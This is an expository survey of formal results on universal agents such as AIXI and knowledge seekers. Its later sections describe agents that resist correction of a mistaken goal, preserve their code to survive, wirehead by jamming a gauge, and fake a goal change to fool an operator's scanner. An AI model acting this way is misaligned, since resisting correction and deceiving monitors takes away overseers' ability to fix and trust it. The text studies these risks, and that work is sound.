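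Suppose the agent has two equally likely candidates, A and B. The table compares how unpredictable each source is (its entropy, which the logarithmic agent maximizes) with how much the agent expects to learn from it.

| Source | Entropy, in bits | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lever that shows 0 under A and 1 under B | 1 | 1 |
| Worn lever that does so nine times in ten | 1 | 0.53 |
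| One digit of static | 1 | 0 |
| Eight digits of static | 8 | 0 |

The difference between the two columns is the noise. A deterministic world has no noise, so the logarithmic agent and KL-KSA agree on the value of every experiment.

Another version of the browser maze has a tile near a corner that produces random observations and no reward. Both of the 2011-style agents get stuck watching it and stop exploring, while KL-KSA ignores it and explores the rest of the maze.

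Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI's prior guarantees only that an agent learns the value of its own course of action, so an agent that never pulls the right lever may never find out what it does. They also report that KL-KSA is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Orseau thought, more tentatively, that the new agent would be less of a "monomaniac" than the old one, and would leave a source of information for a while to explore elsewhere before coming back.

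Leike and Hutter found that the logarithmic agent can also go wrong when a world may stop producing observations. In their example, one action would tell two candidate worlds apart, but it yields an observation only 10% of the time, and otherwise the world ends. A second action yields the same observation under both candidates half of the time. If the agent leaves the probability of the world ending out of its sums, it scores the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it takes the action that teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this.

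The distinction between noise and information also matters for ordinary reinforcement learners, because their designers often add exploration bonuses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts AIXI with systems that get a bonus for novelty or for high-entropy observations. AIXI explores only when it expects the results to be useful, and it stops once it is sure enough about its environment. A bonus for high entropy has the same flaw as the 2011 agent, because a system can earn it indefinitely by watching static.

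### What is such an agent good for?

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to implementing artificial general intelligence in a world where agents have many ways to deceive themselves. They judged agents by whether they behave as designed. Hibbard objected that the knowledge seeker's design serves no human goal. Ring and Orseau and Hibbard can both be right. At the water valve, a knowledge seeker would work the lever until it could predict the gauge and the pipe, then move on to something else. It would not jam the gauge to get a high reading, but it would not keep the water running either.

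Curiosity can be made useful by building it into a reward learner. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore. When BayesExp could gain more information by exploring than a threshold that shrinks over time, it acts as a KL-KSA for a while. Otherwise it maximizes reward. With suitable discounting of future rewards, the average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero over time in every computable environment, including those with chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built a reward learner whose value converges to the optimum itself, not just on average, with exploration based on the 2013 knowledge seeker.

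Ring and Orseau's first statement left open whether a reward maximizer explores enough to find a delusion box. The theorem implies that BayesExp does. If a box is always available and honest work always yields clearly less than the maximum reward, the optimal policy is to use the box at every step, so an agent whose average shortfall from that policy tends to zero must end up using the box almost all the time. Knowledge-seeking is the one drive that resists the box, but adding it to a reward maximizer makes it more certain that the agent will find the box and use it.

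### The dangers of pure curiosity

The knowledge seeker's formula does not penalize damage. When an experiment destroys something, the agent loses only the information that the thing could still have provided. So the agent's only reason to spare something is that it hasn't finished studying it.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explained to MIRI that an agent trying only to predict its future might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because it could predict perfectly there. A knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value because there is nothing to learn inside.

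The case is harder when the agent only suspects a trap. Suppose a door has a 50% chance of leading to a trap, and each later step counts 90% as much as the one before. Ordinary experiments outside yield 1 bit per step, worth 10 bits in total. Opening the door yields 1 bit by revealing whether it leads to a trap, plus a 50% chance of continuing with experiments worth 9 bits. The expected total is 5.5 bits, so the agent leaves the door shut. But the agent gradually exhausts the ordinary experiments, and once they yield less than about 0.18 bits per step, it opens the door.

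*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for reward learners rather than knowledge seekers. An agent that explores enough to guarantee asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated in a world where it can repeatedly risk either. The cause is the same as with the door, since an agent that must find out what every action does will eventually try one it can't recover from.

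## What does a universal agent do when its own code can be changed?

In the setups so far, the world cannot affect an agent's computation, so even an agent that has walked into a trap keeps its program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. A real machine's program, however, sits in memory that the machine itself or somebody else could overwrite.

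Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* first lets the agent rewrite its own code and then lets the environment read that code. In their delusion-box paper, the environment can both read and write the agent's code.

### An agent that picks its next program

A universal agent needs infinite computation, which no program running inside the world can perform. Orseau and Ring therefore split the agent into an executor, $E$, and a piece of code, $c$. The executor is fictional: it finishes any computation instantly, even an infinite one, and nothing can alter it. The code is ordinary text, at most tens of kilobytes long, that specifies what the executor computes.

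At each step the executor takes the current code and the history, and returns an action together with the code to run at the next step:

$$\langle a_t, c_t \rangle = E(c_{t-1}, h)$$

To stay as it is, the agent names its current code again. The initial code contains the value formula of the earlier agents, with one change:

$$v_t(h, \langle a, c\rangle) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

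The earlier formula ended with the best next action because the agent assumed it would still be the one choosing. Here the last term contains $c(h')$, the new program's choice after the history $h'$. The agent works out how each candidate program would behave and scores that behavior with its current utility function, horizon function and prior.

Suppose the agent knows that the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever 0.8, and that it counts ten steps equally. If it keeps its code and pulls right every time, it gets a total of 8. If it pulls right once and then becomes a program that always pulls left, it gets 0.8 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.3, so it keeps its code.

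Orseau and Ring's first statement is that such an agent is optimal by its own prior, horizon function and utility function. If a better program existed, the agent would see that it scored higher and switch to it. It never has to switch, though, because the executor's unlimited speed lets the current code simulate the better program and copy its actions. An agent on a real machine would often have reason to rewrite itself to run faster, but the executor removes that motive. They argue this informally, and remark that one could call the agent optimal by definition.

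Five years later, Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that if the agent's first program is optimal by a value formula equivalent to this one, every program it later switches to also acts optimally by the original standard. This holds for the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. The proof assumes that neither the utility nor the observations depend on the agent's changes to itself, which Everitt and colleagues considered mainly a technical assumption.

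The theorem also needs a perfect maximizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same setup but let the agent fall short of the best choice by up to $\epsilon$. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the value the agent can lose by step $t$ is, in the worst case and up to a constant factor,

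$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where the second term is all the value there is. The loss grows because discounting makes distant damage look small. A program that will go badly wrong in 60 steps costs almost nothing by today's reckoning, so switching to it is within the error that the agent allows itself. Sixty steps later, that program is in charge. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that starts within a thousandth of the best possible value could by this formula have lost everything by step 67. An agent that cannot rewrite itself chooses afresh each time and stays within $\epsilon$ of the best.

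But Tětek and colleagues also proved that an agent which maximizes perfectly does not get worse over time, even if its beliefs or utility function are slightly wrong.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Once the environment can read an agent's code, the agent's observations can depend on its current code as well as its actions. Orseau and Ring explored this with a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit. A Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you choose. The operation will also make you "as intelligent as a stone", and it might go wrong. For an agent, the operation replaces its code with a simpleton, a program that repeats one action forever and always names itself as its successor.

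In the lever example, suppose the environment reads the agent's code and gives a reward of 1 per step to the program that only pulls left. Accepting the offer is worth 0.8 + 9 × 1 = 9.8, while keeping the current code is worth 8. The earlier argument fails because the agent can no longer get the same reward by imitating that program. If it keeps its code and always pulls left, it still gets 0.5 per step. The assumption in Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes this case.

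If the agent isn't sure that the offer is genuine, it compares 8 with a gamble between 9.8 and 5.3, and accepts when the probability that the offer is genuine is above 60%. (Orseau and Ring's threshold, which has the same form as the one for the delusion box, would be 83% here.) Unlike with the delusion box, a longer horizon doesn't make a doubtful offer worth trying, because a simpleton cannot change back. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* likewise warns that an agent which accepts a false offer ends up with a very low payoff. The agent therefore can't test whether the offer is genuine by accepting it, and needs other evidence. Orseau and Ring assume that the agent understands the proposal.

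The offer has to suit the agent, so they varied it. They also included a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its code is the original and 0 otherwise.

| Agent | What the simpleton would get | If the agent knows its environment | If it has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | a reward of 1 at every step | accepts | accepts once sure enough |
| Goal seeker | a goal it can't reach otherwise | accepts | accepts once other routes have failed |
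| Prediction seeker | an easily predictable world | accepts | unclear |
| Knowledge seeker | a highly complex stream of observations | accepts | accepts once little else is left to learn |
| Survival agent | no offer is possible | – | – |

The learning goal seeker tries every other way to reach its goal first. Each failure rules out environments in which that way would have worked, until most of the remaining weight is on the environment that requires the operation. Such an environment may not exist for every goal, and Orseau and Ring claim only that the agent accepts the operation "for some goals".

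They left open whether the learning prediction seeker would accept the offer, because it can make only a limited number of errors anyway. To be confident that the offer is genuine, it must already know its environment well, and by then it may predict well enough without the operation.

The knowledge seeker behaves as it did at the door that might lead to a trap, and accepts the change to its code once it has little left to learn from ordinary experiments. It gets real information in return, but the change leaves it unable to draw conclusions from that information, and its formula doesn't require that it be able to.

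The survival agent is immune because the offer would contradict itself: the agent gets maximal utility by keeping its original code forever, but accepting means giving that code up. Orseau and Ring's impression was that sufficiently complex agents take the Gambit and that agents with simpler behavior are harder to tempt. A better explanation for the survival agent's resistance is that its utility function depends on its code. The other agents' utility functions depend on what happens to the agent, and the same things can still happen to it after it becomes a simpleton.

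Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* retells the Gambit with a different offer, in which the agent's utility function is replaced and the simpleton is blissful by the new one. A commenter on the post pointed out that an agent that judges the future by its present utility function would refuse this swap. Orseau and Ring's offer, by contrast, gives the agent the highest possible value by its existing standard.

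### Why "optimal" stops meaning much

The usual test of a learning agent is asymptotic optimality. The agent makes a mistake whenever its ideal variant, given the same history, would act differently, and it passes if the fraction of its actions that are mistakes tends to zero.

An agent that can rewrite itself can pass this test without learning anything. Suppose that on the first step it becomes a simpleton, an agent that always repeats the same action. The ideal agent must become a simpleton too in order to follow the same history. Both then take the same action at every step, so the learner never makes a mistake.

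Orseau and Ring tried a stricter rule for judging optimality. The ideal agent takes the same actions as the learner but keeps its own code, so an agent that cripples itself is held responsible for every later error. Under this rule, no reward maximizer is optimal in all environments. If it always refuses the Gambit, it fails where the offer is genuine. If it ever accepts, it fails where the offer is a trick, because the ideal agent can still earn reward while the learner repeats one action forever. They reported finding no definition of optimality that avoided problems of this kind.

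### When the world can rewrite the agent

In the second half of the delusion paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, the world behind the delusion box. The agent now outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its next code. The environment returns an observation and the code that the executor will run next, which may differ from the agent's proposal. The executor itself cannot be changed. The agent is mortal in the sense that the environment can replace its code with a program that no longer pursues its utility.

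A survival agent in such a world learns about dangers to avoid them, but only as far as learning seems safe. Suppose one button leaves the agent alone, while another deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent believes this strongly enough, it never presses the second button again, so it would never find out if that button later became harmless or even useful.

The best-known claim in this part of the paper is that a reward maximizer with a delusion box turns into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argued for it under two conditions:

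- The agent's code can be only the original program or a simpleton that makes the delusion box output 0 forever, and so never gets any reward.
- The agent can fake its reward and still see everything that the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

As long as its code is intact, the agent can have the box write a reward of 1 at each step. If the code changes, the reward is 0 from then on. The most reward it can collect is therefore the number of steps its code survives, which is also what the survival agent maximizes. The second condition keeps the reward maximizer as well informed about threats as the survival agent.

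For agents that know their environment, this argument is close to a proof. The survival agent's utility doesn't depend on what the box writes, so the two act the same way toward the world but may set the box differently. For agents that have to learn, Ring and Orseau only thought it reasonable to expect similar behavior in the limit.

A reward maximizer protects its code only when losing it would reduce its reward. This is why the same kind of agent gives up its code in the Gambit but protects it in the survival argument. The Gambit assumes the simpleton gets a reward of 1 at every step, while the survival argument assumes it gets 0.

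A working delusion box also makes the Gambit less tempting, because an agent that already gets a reward of 1 at every step gains nothing from a promise of 1. But the offer becomes attractive again if the agent is in danger. Suppose that at every step it has a 10% chance of losing its code and all later reward, and that the world guarantees a simpleton a reward of 1 per step. Over ten steps, the reward maximizer expects about 5.9 if it refuses and 10 if it accepts, so it accepts. A survival agent in the same danger expects about 5.9 from refusing and 0 from accepting, so it refuses. Ring and Orseau's abstract says the equivalence holds "under reasonable circumstances", which must include that nobody rewards the simpleton.

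The other agents find it harder to survive while using the box. While the goal seeker is faking its goal, it can't watch for threats. Ring and Orseau expected it either to pursue the goal in the real world or to use the box only after reaching a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. How much safety it needs depends on the goal. For example, the agent that wants three camera frames of a hilltop has to survive for only three steps.

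The prediction seeker aims to keep using the box for as long as possible, so it resembles a survival agent if a change to its code would expose it to the unpredictable real world. It faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it must learn about the world to live longer, and learning means making prediction errors.

The knowledge seeker also has a reason to protect its code, since it needs intelligence to choose good experiments. But Ring and Orseau argued, using the related surprise-seeking agent, that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent. The surprise seeker needs intact code to be surprised, if the simpleton sees only zeros, but intact code isn't enough, because it also has to find things it didn't expect.

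### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau had to add mortality to the agent's world. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AIXI's prior already contains a form of it. Some programs in the prior eventually stop producing output but keep computing forever. Suppose that, after some history, programs with 40% of the weight would output a 0 next, programs with another 40% would output a 1, and the remaining 20% would output nothing more. The probabilities of the next observations then add up to only 0.8. The designer can't remove all the programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

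Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If no observation arrives, the agent never acts again, because it chooses each action in response to an observation. In Ring and Orseau's version of death, by contrast, the simpleton still receives observations and can still earn reward.

They proved that every course of action has the same value under this reading as in a world where the dead agent stays forever in a state with reward 0. That 0 comes from the value formula, in which steps that never happen add nothing to the sum, and not from anyone's choice. It stays at 0 when the designer shifts all the other rewards.

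Two theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't affect a reward maximizer's choices, because it changes the total for every course of action equally. When the agent can die, the total changes less for a shorter life, so its choices can change.

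In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, subtracting a constant from the rewards changes which action the agent chooses. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Always playing safe is then worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

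Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't depend on a condition that the agent might learn to get around. The researchers acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end its existence would be hard.

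An agent that must learn its environment has a further problem, because it observes only the histories in which it is alive. Suppose the true world kills the agent with a probability of 10% at each step, and AIXI initially considers an otherwise identical safe world just as likely. After 22 steps of survival, AIXI considers the safe world about ten times as likely as the true one, and after 44 steps about a hundred times. Only the agent's death could count against the safe world, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying from the actions it actually takes tends to zero, even when the danger is real. It may still believe that actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, are deadly, because it gathers no evidence that it would survive them.

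These results depend on interpreting missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (Hutter also co-wrote the 2016 paper) wrote that they knew of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. A program that stops producing output may just have failed as a predictor. On this view, the missing 0.2 represents total ignorance about what comes next, and it can be divided among the possible continuations in any way. To get a single value, Wyeth and Hutter used an integral that assumes the worst continuation.

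If the worst possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the result is the same as under the death reading. The two readings differ in the example, where the worst possible reward is 1 before the shift and −2 after it.

| | Safe, rewards 1 and 2 | Risky, rewards 1 and 2 | Safe, rewards −2 and −1 | Risky, rewards −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing probability as death | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
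| Missing probability as ignorance | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.67 |

Under the ignorance reading, the agent takes the risk in both cases, and shifting the rewards no longer changes its choice because no outcome is fixed at 0. Wyeth and Hutter conceded that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Another option is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which removes death from the agent's beliefs. However, they were still looking for a philosophical justification for any particular way of rescaling.

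## When does an agent that can change its goals keep them?

An agent that can rewrite its code can also rewrite its goal. If the goal is hard to reach, the agent could replace it with a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens, and get a perfect score without tampering with its sensors.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would not change its goals, because it has to judge the change by the goals it has now. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. From then on it works against everything it used to want, so an agent that foresees such a change will protect its utility function. The argument also covers milder changes. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement by Omohundro, a chess robot resists a change that would have it play checkers as well.

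Dewey applied the point to universal agents in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*. His proposed agent maximizes a fixed utility function of its whole history, and it chooses actions using its current function, not one it may have later. It could change the function, but doing so would probably lead to histories that score badly under the current one.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard turned the argument into a proposition in his 2012 paper. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from histories, and Hibbard's policies return two things, an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ to use next. The value of a policy is

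$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad \langle a', \pi' \rangle = \pi(h)$$

where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The agent's own policy, $\pi^*$, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proved that $\pi^*$ then always names itself as the next policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other policy were a strictly better successor. Then after some possible next observation, that policy would be worth more than $\pi^*$. But at that point $\pi^*$ chooses the best available action and successor, and the other policy's choices are among those available, so $\pi^*$ can't be worth less.

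Hibbard needed three assumptions. The discount $\gamma$ is constant. The environment cannot read or write the agent's policy, which rules out the Simpleton Gambit. The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain, which Hibbard thought reasonable because an agent has no reason to make the effort of rewriting itself for no improvement.

Everitt and colleagues considered the third assumption a weakness, because it means Hibbard had found one optimal policy that doesn't modify itself, when other optimal policies might. They also pointed out that his proposition holds even for an agent that doesn't realize that changing itself will affect its later actions.

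### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues split each action into an ordinary action and a change to the agent. Depending on the version of their model, the agent chooses either its next policy or its next utility function, which its later self pursues optimally. The versions are nearly interchangeable because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 when the agent acts as that policy would and 0 otherwise. The agent can make any change at any step. This assumption deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do, so that a guarantee for this agent also covers less capable ones.

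They then compared three value functions. Let $h'$ be the history after the next observation, $u$ and $\pi$ the agent's present utility function and policy, and $u_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the ones that its action puts in place:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{\text{new}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
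\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(h')\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every future step with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly expects the new policy to choose its actions after a modification.

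Suppose the agent controls a water valve. Its goal, "water", gives a utility of 0.8 for each step the valve is open and 0 for each step it is closed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 10. On the first step only, the agent may switch to one of two other goals. "Dry" gives 0.7 for a closed valve and 0 for an open one, and "easy" gives 1 whatever happens. The agent breaks ties between goals and between valve positions alphabetically, so closed comes before open.

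| | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of switching to "dry" | 7 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Value of switching to "easy" | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Value of keeping "water" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Choice | easy | dry | water |
| What the agent really achieves, by the "water" goal | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the easy goal because it will be fully satisfied afterwards. It doesn't open the valve even on the first step, because that step is already scored under the new goal.

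The ignorant agent expects to keep opening the valve whichever goal it has, so it values all three options equally and breaks the tie alphabetically. It opens the valve once, and then its later self closes the valve permanently.

The realistic agent foresees that its later self would leave the valve closed under either new goal. Each switch is therefore worth only the 0.8 from the first step, and the agent keeps its goal.

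### The theorems

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, always installing a utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, because its value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy can have. This stays true if the agent also foresees how its behavior will change. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a single self-modification have the same value, so the agent might damage its own circuits by accident.

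Every later policy of the realistic agent acts as well as the original by the original standard, which is the theorem from the previous section. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and could hand over to a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Every observation has a probability above 0 in this model, so that successor is worth strictly less than the original policy, and the agent won't choose it. The next policy therefore acts optimally too, and so does every policy after it.

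Everitt and colleagues summed up the three theorems by saying that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges the future by its current utility function. Here "only if" means that at least one optimal policy of the other agents does harm, not that all their optimal policies do. In the example, the ignorant agent would have kept its original goal if that goal had been called "aqua".

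They also called it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function is the expected original utility of what the agent will really do. The theorem also shows that this holds however the agent breaks ties, an issue Hibbard had to assume away. As a result, designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Such a penalty would be hard to get right because some changes are useful, like a rewrite that makes the agent faster and leaves its behavior essentially the same.

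### Keeping a bad goal

The theorem applies to whatever goal the agent starts with, so the agent also keeps a mistaken one. Suppose the designers of the valve controller wanted to keep a basement dry but gave it the "water" goal by mistake. If they try to correct it, the realistic agent again compares 0.8 with 8, and would give up as much as 7.2 to stop them. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents. It comes from the same comparison that stops these agents from switching to the easy goal.

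A realistic agent may also remove useful parts of its own design, such as exploration. Designers often make a learner take occasional random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. These actions usually lower expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

The theorem also doesn't rule out using the delusion box. Suppose the agent's utility is the reading on a flow gauge, which shows 0.8 when the valve is open, and the agent can jam the gauge at 1. Jamming the gauge has a value of 10 and keeping the valve open has a value of 8, so the realistic agent jams the gauge. It still refuses the "easy" goal, because a later self that was content with any reading would have no reason to keep the gauge jammed. Preserving its goal therefore makes a reward maximizer more persistent at wireheading.

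Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that gets rewards through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1. A realistic agent won't use the command, since its later self would then stop trying to win. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning. They use "wireheading" only for such tampering with incoming evidence, and treat changing the utility function as a separate problem, hedonistic self-modification.

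Hedonistic self-modification could be the more dangerous of the two for anyone trying to stop the agent. In Everitt and colleagues' worst case, the modified agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. They thought it might instead not care whether anyone shut it down.

### What if the agent can't foresee the effects?

The realistic agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do to it. Everitt and colleagues wanted to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn about its effects, but they didn't do so in the 2016 paper.

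Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof. These agents face a different difficulty. Each must reason formally about a successor that reasons in much the same way, and Gödel-style arguments limit what a system can prove about itself. If the agent's rules for trusting its successor are too strong, they become inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it can't approve even obviously good ones.

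### What if the agent makes small mistakes?

A self-modifying agent whose choices fall slightly short of the best can lose everything over time. Tětek and colleagues compared this flaw with three others: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs and the wrong discount factor. For three of the four flaws, the table gives the most an agent can lose, up to a constant factor, when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the error is 0.01. With these values, the most any agent can get is 10.

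| Flaw | Largest loss | Example | Grows over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to $\epsilon$ short of the best | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 by step 67 | yes |
| Utility off by up to $\epsilon$ per step | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 | no |
| Probabilities off by up to $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 | no |

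The formula in the first row comes from the discount. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\delta\gamma^{t-1}$ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of $\epsilon$ may accept any $\delta$ up to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can come close to this limit, using a chain of policies in which each selects the next. With the numbers above, the policies in the chain take the right action for 66 steps and the wrong one forever after.

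The loss can happen sooner when the agent discounts more heavily. An agent that starts within a thousandth of the best possible value could lose everything by step 11 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but not until step 689 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The losses in the other two rows don't grow, because a perfect maximizer judges every possible successor by the same slightly wrong standard. It hands control only to policies that are optimal by that standard, so the 2016 theorem still applies.

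But a loss that doesn't grow can still be very large, for example when an agent uses the wrong discount factor. Suppose the right factor is 0.99, which makes perfect utility forever worth 100, and the agent uses 0.9. It has to choose between perfect utility for seven steps followed by nothing, and nothing for seven steps followed by perfect utility forever. With a factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the right factor, the first is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

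Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 in the first row gives the 2016 theorem. Tětek and colleagues' version holds with probability 1 rather than after every sequence of observations, and they wrote that the stronger statement has easy counterexamples. However, a counterexample would need a sequence of observations with probability 0, and both papers assume that no such sequence exists.

The more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't hold even approximately for an agent that is almost perfect. Every real machine has an $\epsilon$ above 0, and however small it is, the bound on the loss eventually reaches the most the agent could lose. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues did not claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also noted that the loss doesn't matter to someone who truly cares about the future as little as the discount factor implies, but it does matter if the designers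 discounted only to make planning manageable, which they thought likelier.

It isn't clear that the agent could protect itself by allowing for its own mistakes, because its reasoning about them would be open to the same errors. Removing its ability to rewrite itself would stop the loss from growing, but Omohundro thought this hopeless in practice. In his 2008 talk, he said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the computations it can't do itself.

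### When others can read the goal

Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored function has the value zero. If the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete parts it doesn't expect to need. An agent might also add a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let its opponents see this desire so that they don't attack.

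The last exception is the most important, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) expands on it with an informal argument. In its opening story, the programmers of a machine that wants only paperclips fear it and may switch it off. The machine could promise to respect their welfare, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

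If other agents respond only to the machine's behavior, it can keep its old goal and get the same benefits by behaving as if it had the new one. But if they can see at least part of its utility function and respond to that, changing the goal can bring benefits that no behavior under the old goal could. The Simpleton Gambit is tempting for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers neither the gambit nor the case where other agents can see the utility function.

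Suppose the operator of the water valve has a scanner that reads the agent's goal. After the first step, the operator will switch the agent off unless it cares as much about saving power as about water, which would lead it to pump half as much. A realistic agent judges the change by its old "water" goal. By that goal, keeping the goal is worth 0.8 and changing it is worth 0.8 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.4, so the agent changes it. If it can fake the change, it will do that instead whenever the scanner misses more than half of fakes, since an undetected fake is worth 8.

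Miller and colleagues suggested that fierce competition among many equally powerful machines could push very different goals toward nearly the same one. There, an agent could give up most of its present goal because it judges the future by that goal.

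## What changes when memory and computation belong to the environment?

The models so far assume that the agent's history is a perfect record and that the world cannot affect the executor that runs its code. A real machine cannot rely on either assumption. Orseau and Ring dropped both in a pair of papers for the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. One lets the environment rewrite the agent's memory but not its code, and the other puts the whole agent into the environment, which also does the agent's computing.

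### When can an agent tell that its memory is false?

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) models an agent whose entire memory at each step is the environment's previous output, $m_{t+1} = o_t$. An ordinary environment copies the old memory and adds the latest action and observation, but a tampering one can write any history, and the agent then acts on that history.

A memory is true if it has grown by exactly one action and observation per step and no earlier entry has changed. Any other memory is counterfeit. Orseau and Ring's first theorem is that an agent can prove that some memories are counterfeit. Its policy is deterministic, so it can recompute what it would have done at each point in the record. For example, the agent with two levers that counts three rewards always pulls right first, so a memory that begins with a left pull is counterfeit.

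This test checks only actions, so it catches a false observation only when that observation would have led the agent to act differently. The second theorem relies on this limitation. Suppose the environment behaves normally for 10 steps, then deletes the last 5 entries from the agent's memory and changes the final remaining observation. Every remaining action still matches the policy, because the agent chose it before receiving the observation that was changed. The environment can repeat this forever. After 100 steps, it has rewritten the memory 10 times and the agent remembers 50 steps. The environment can also extract more information than the agent realizes by returning the agent to an earlier point and recording what it does after a different observation.

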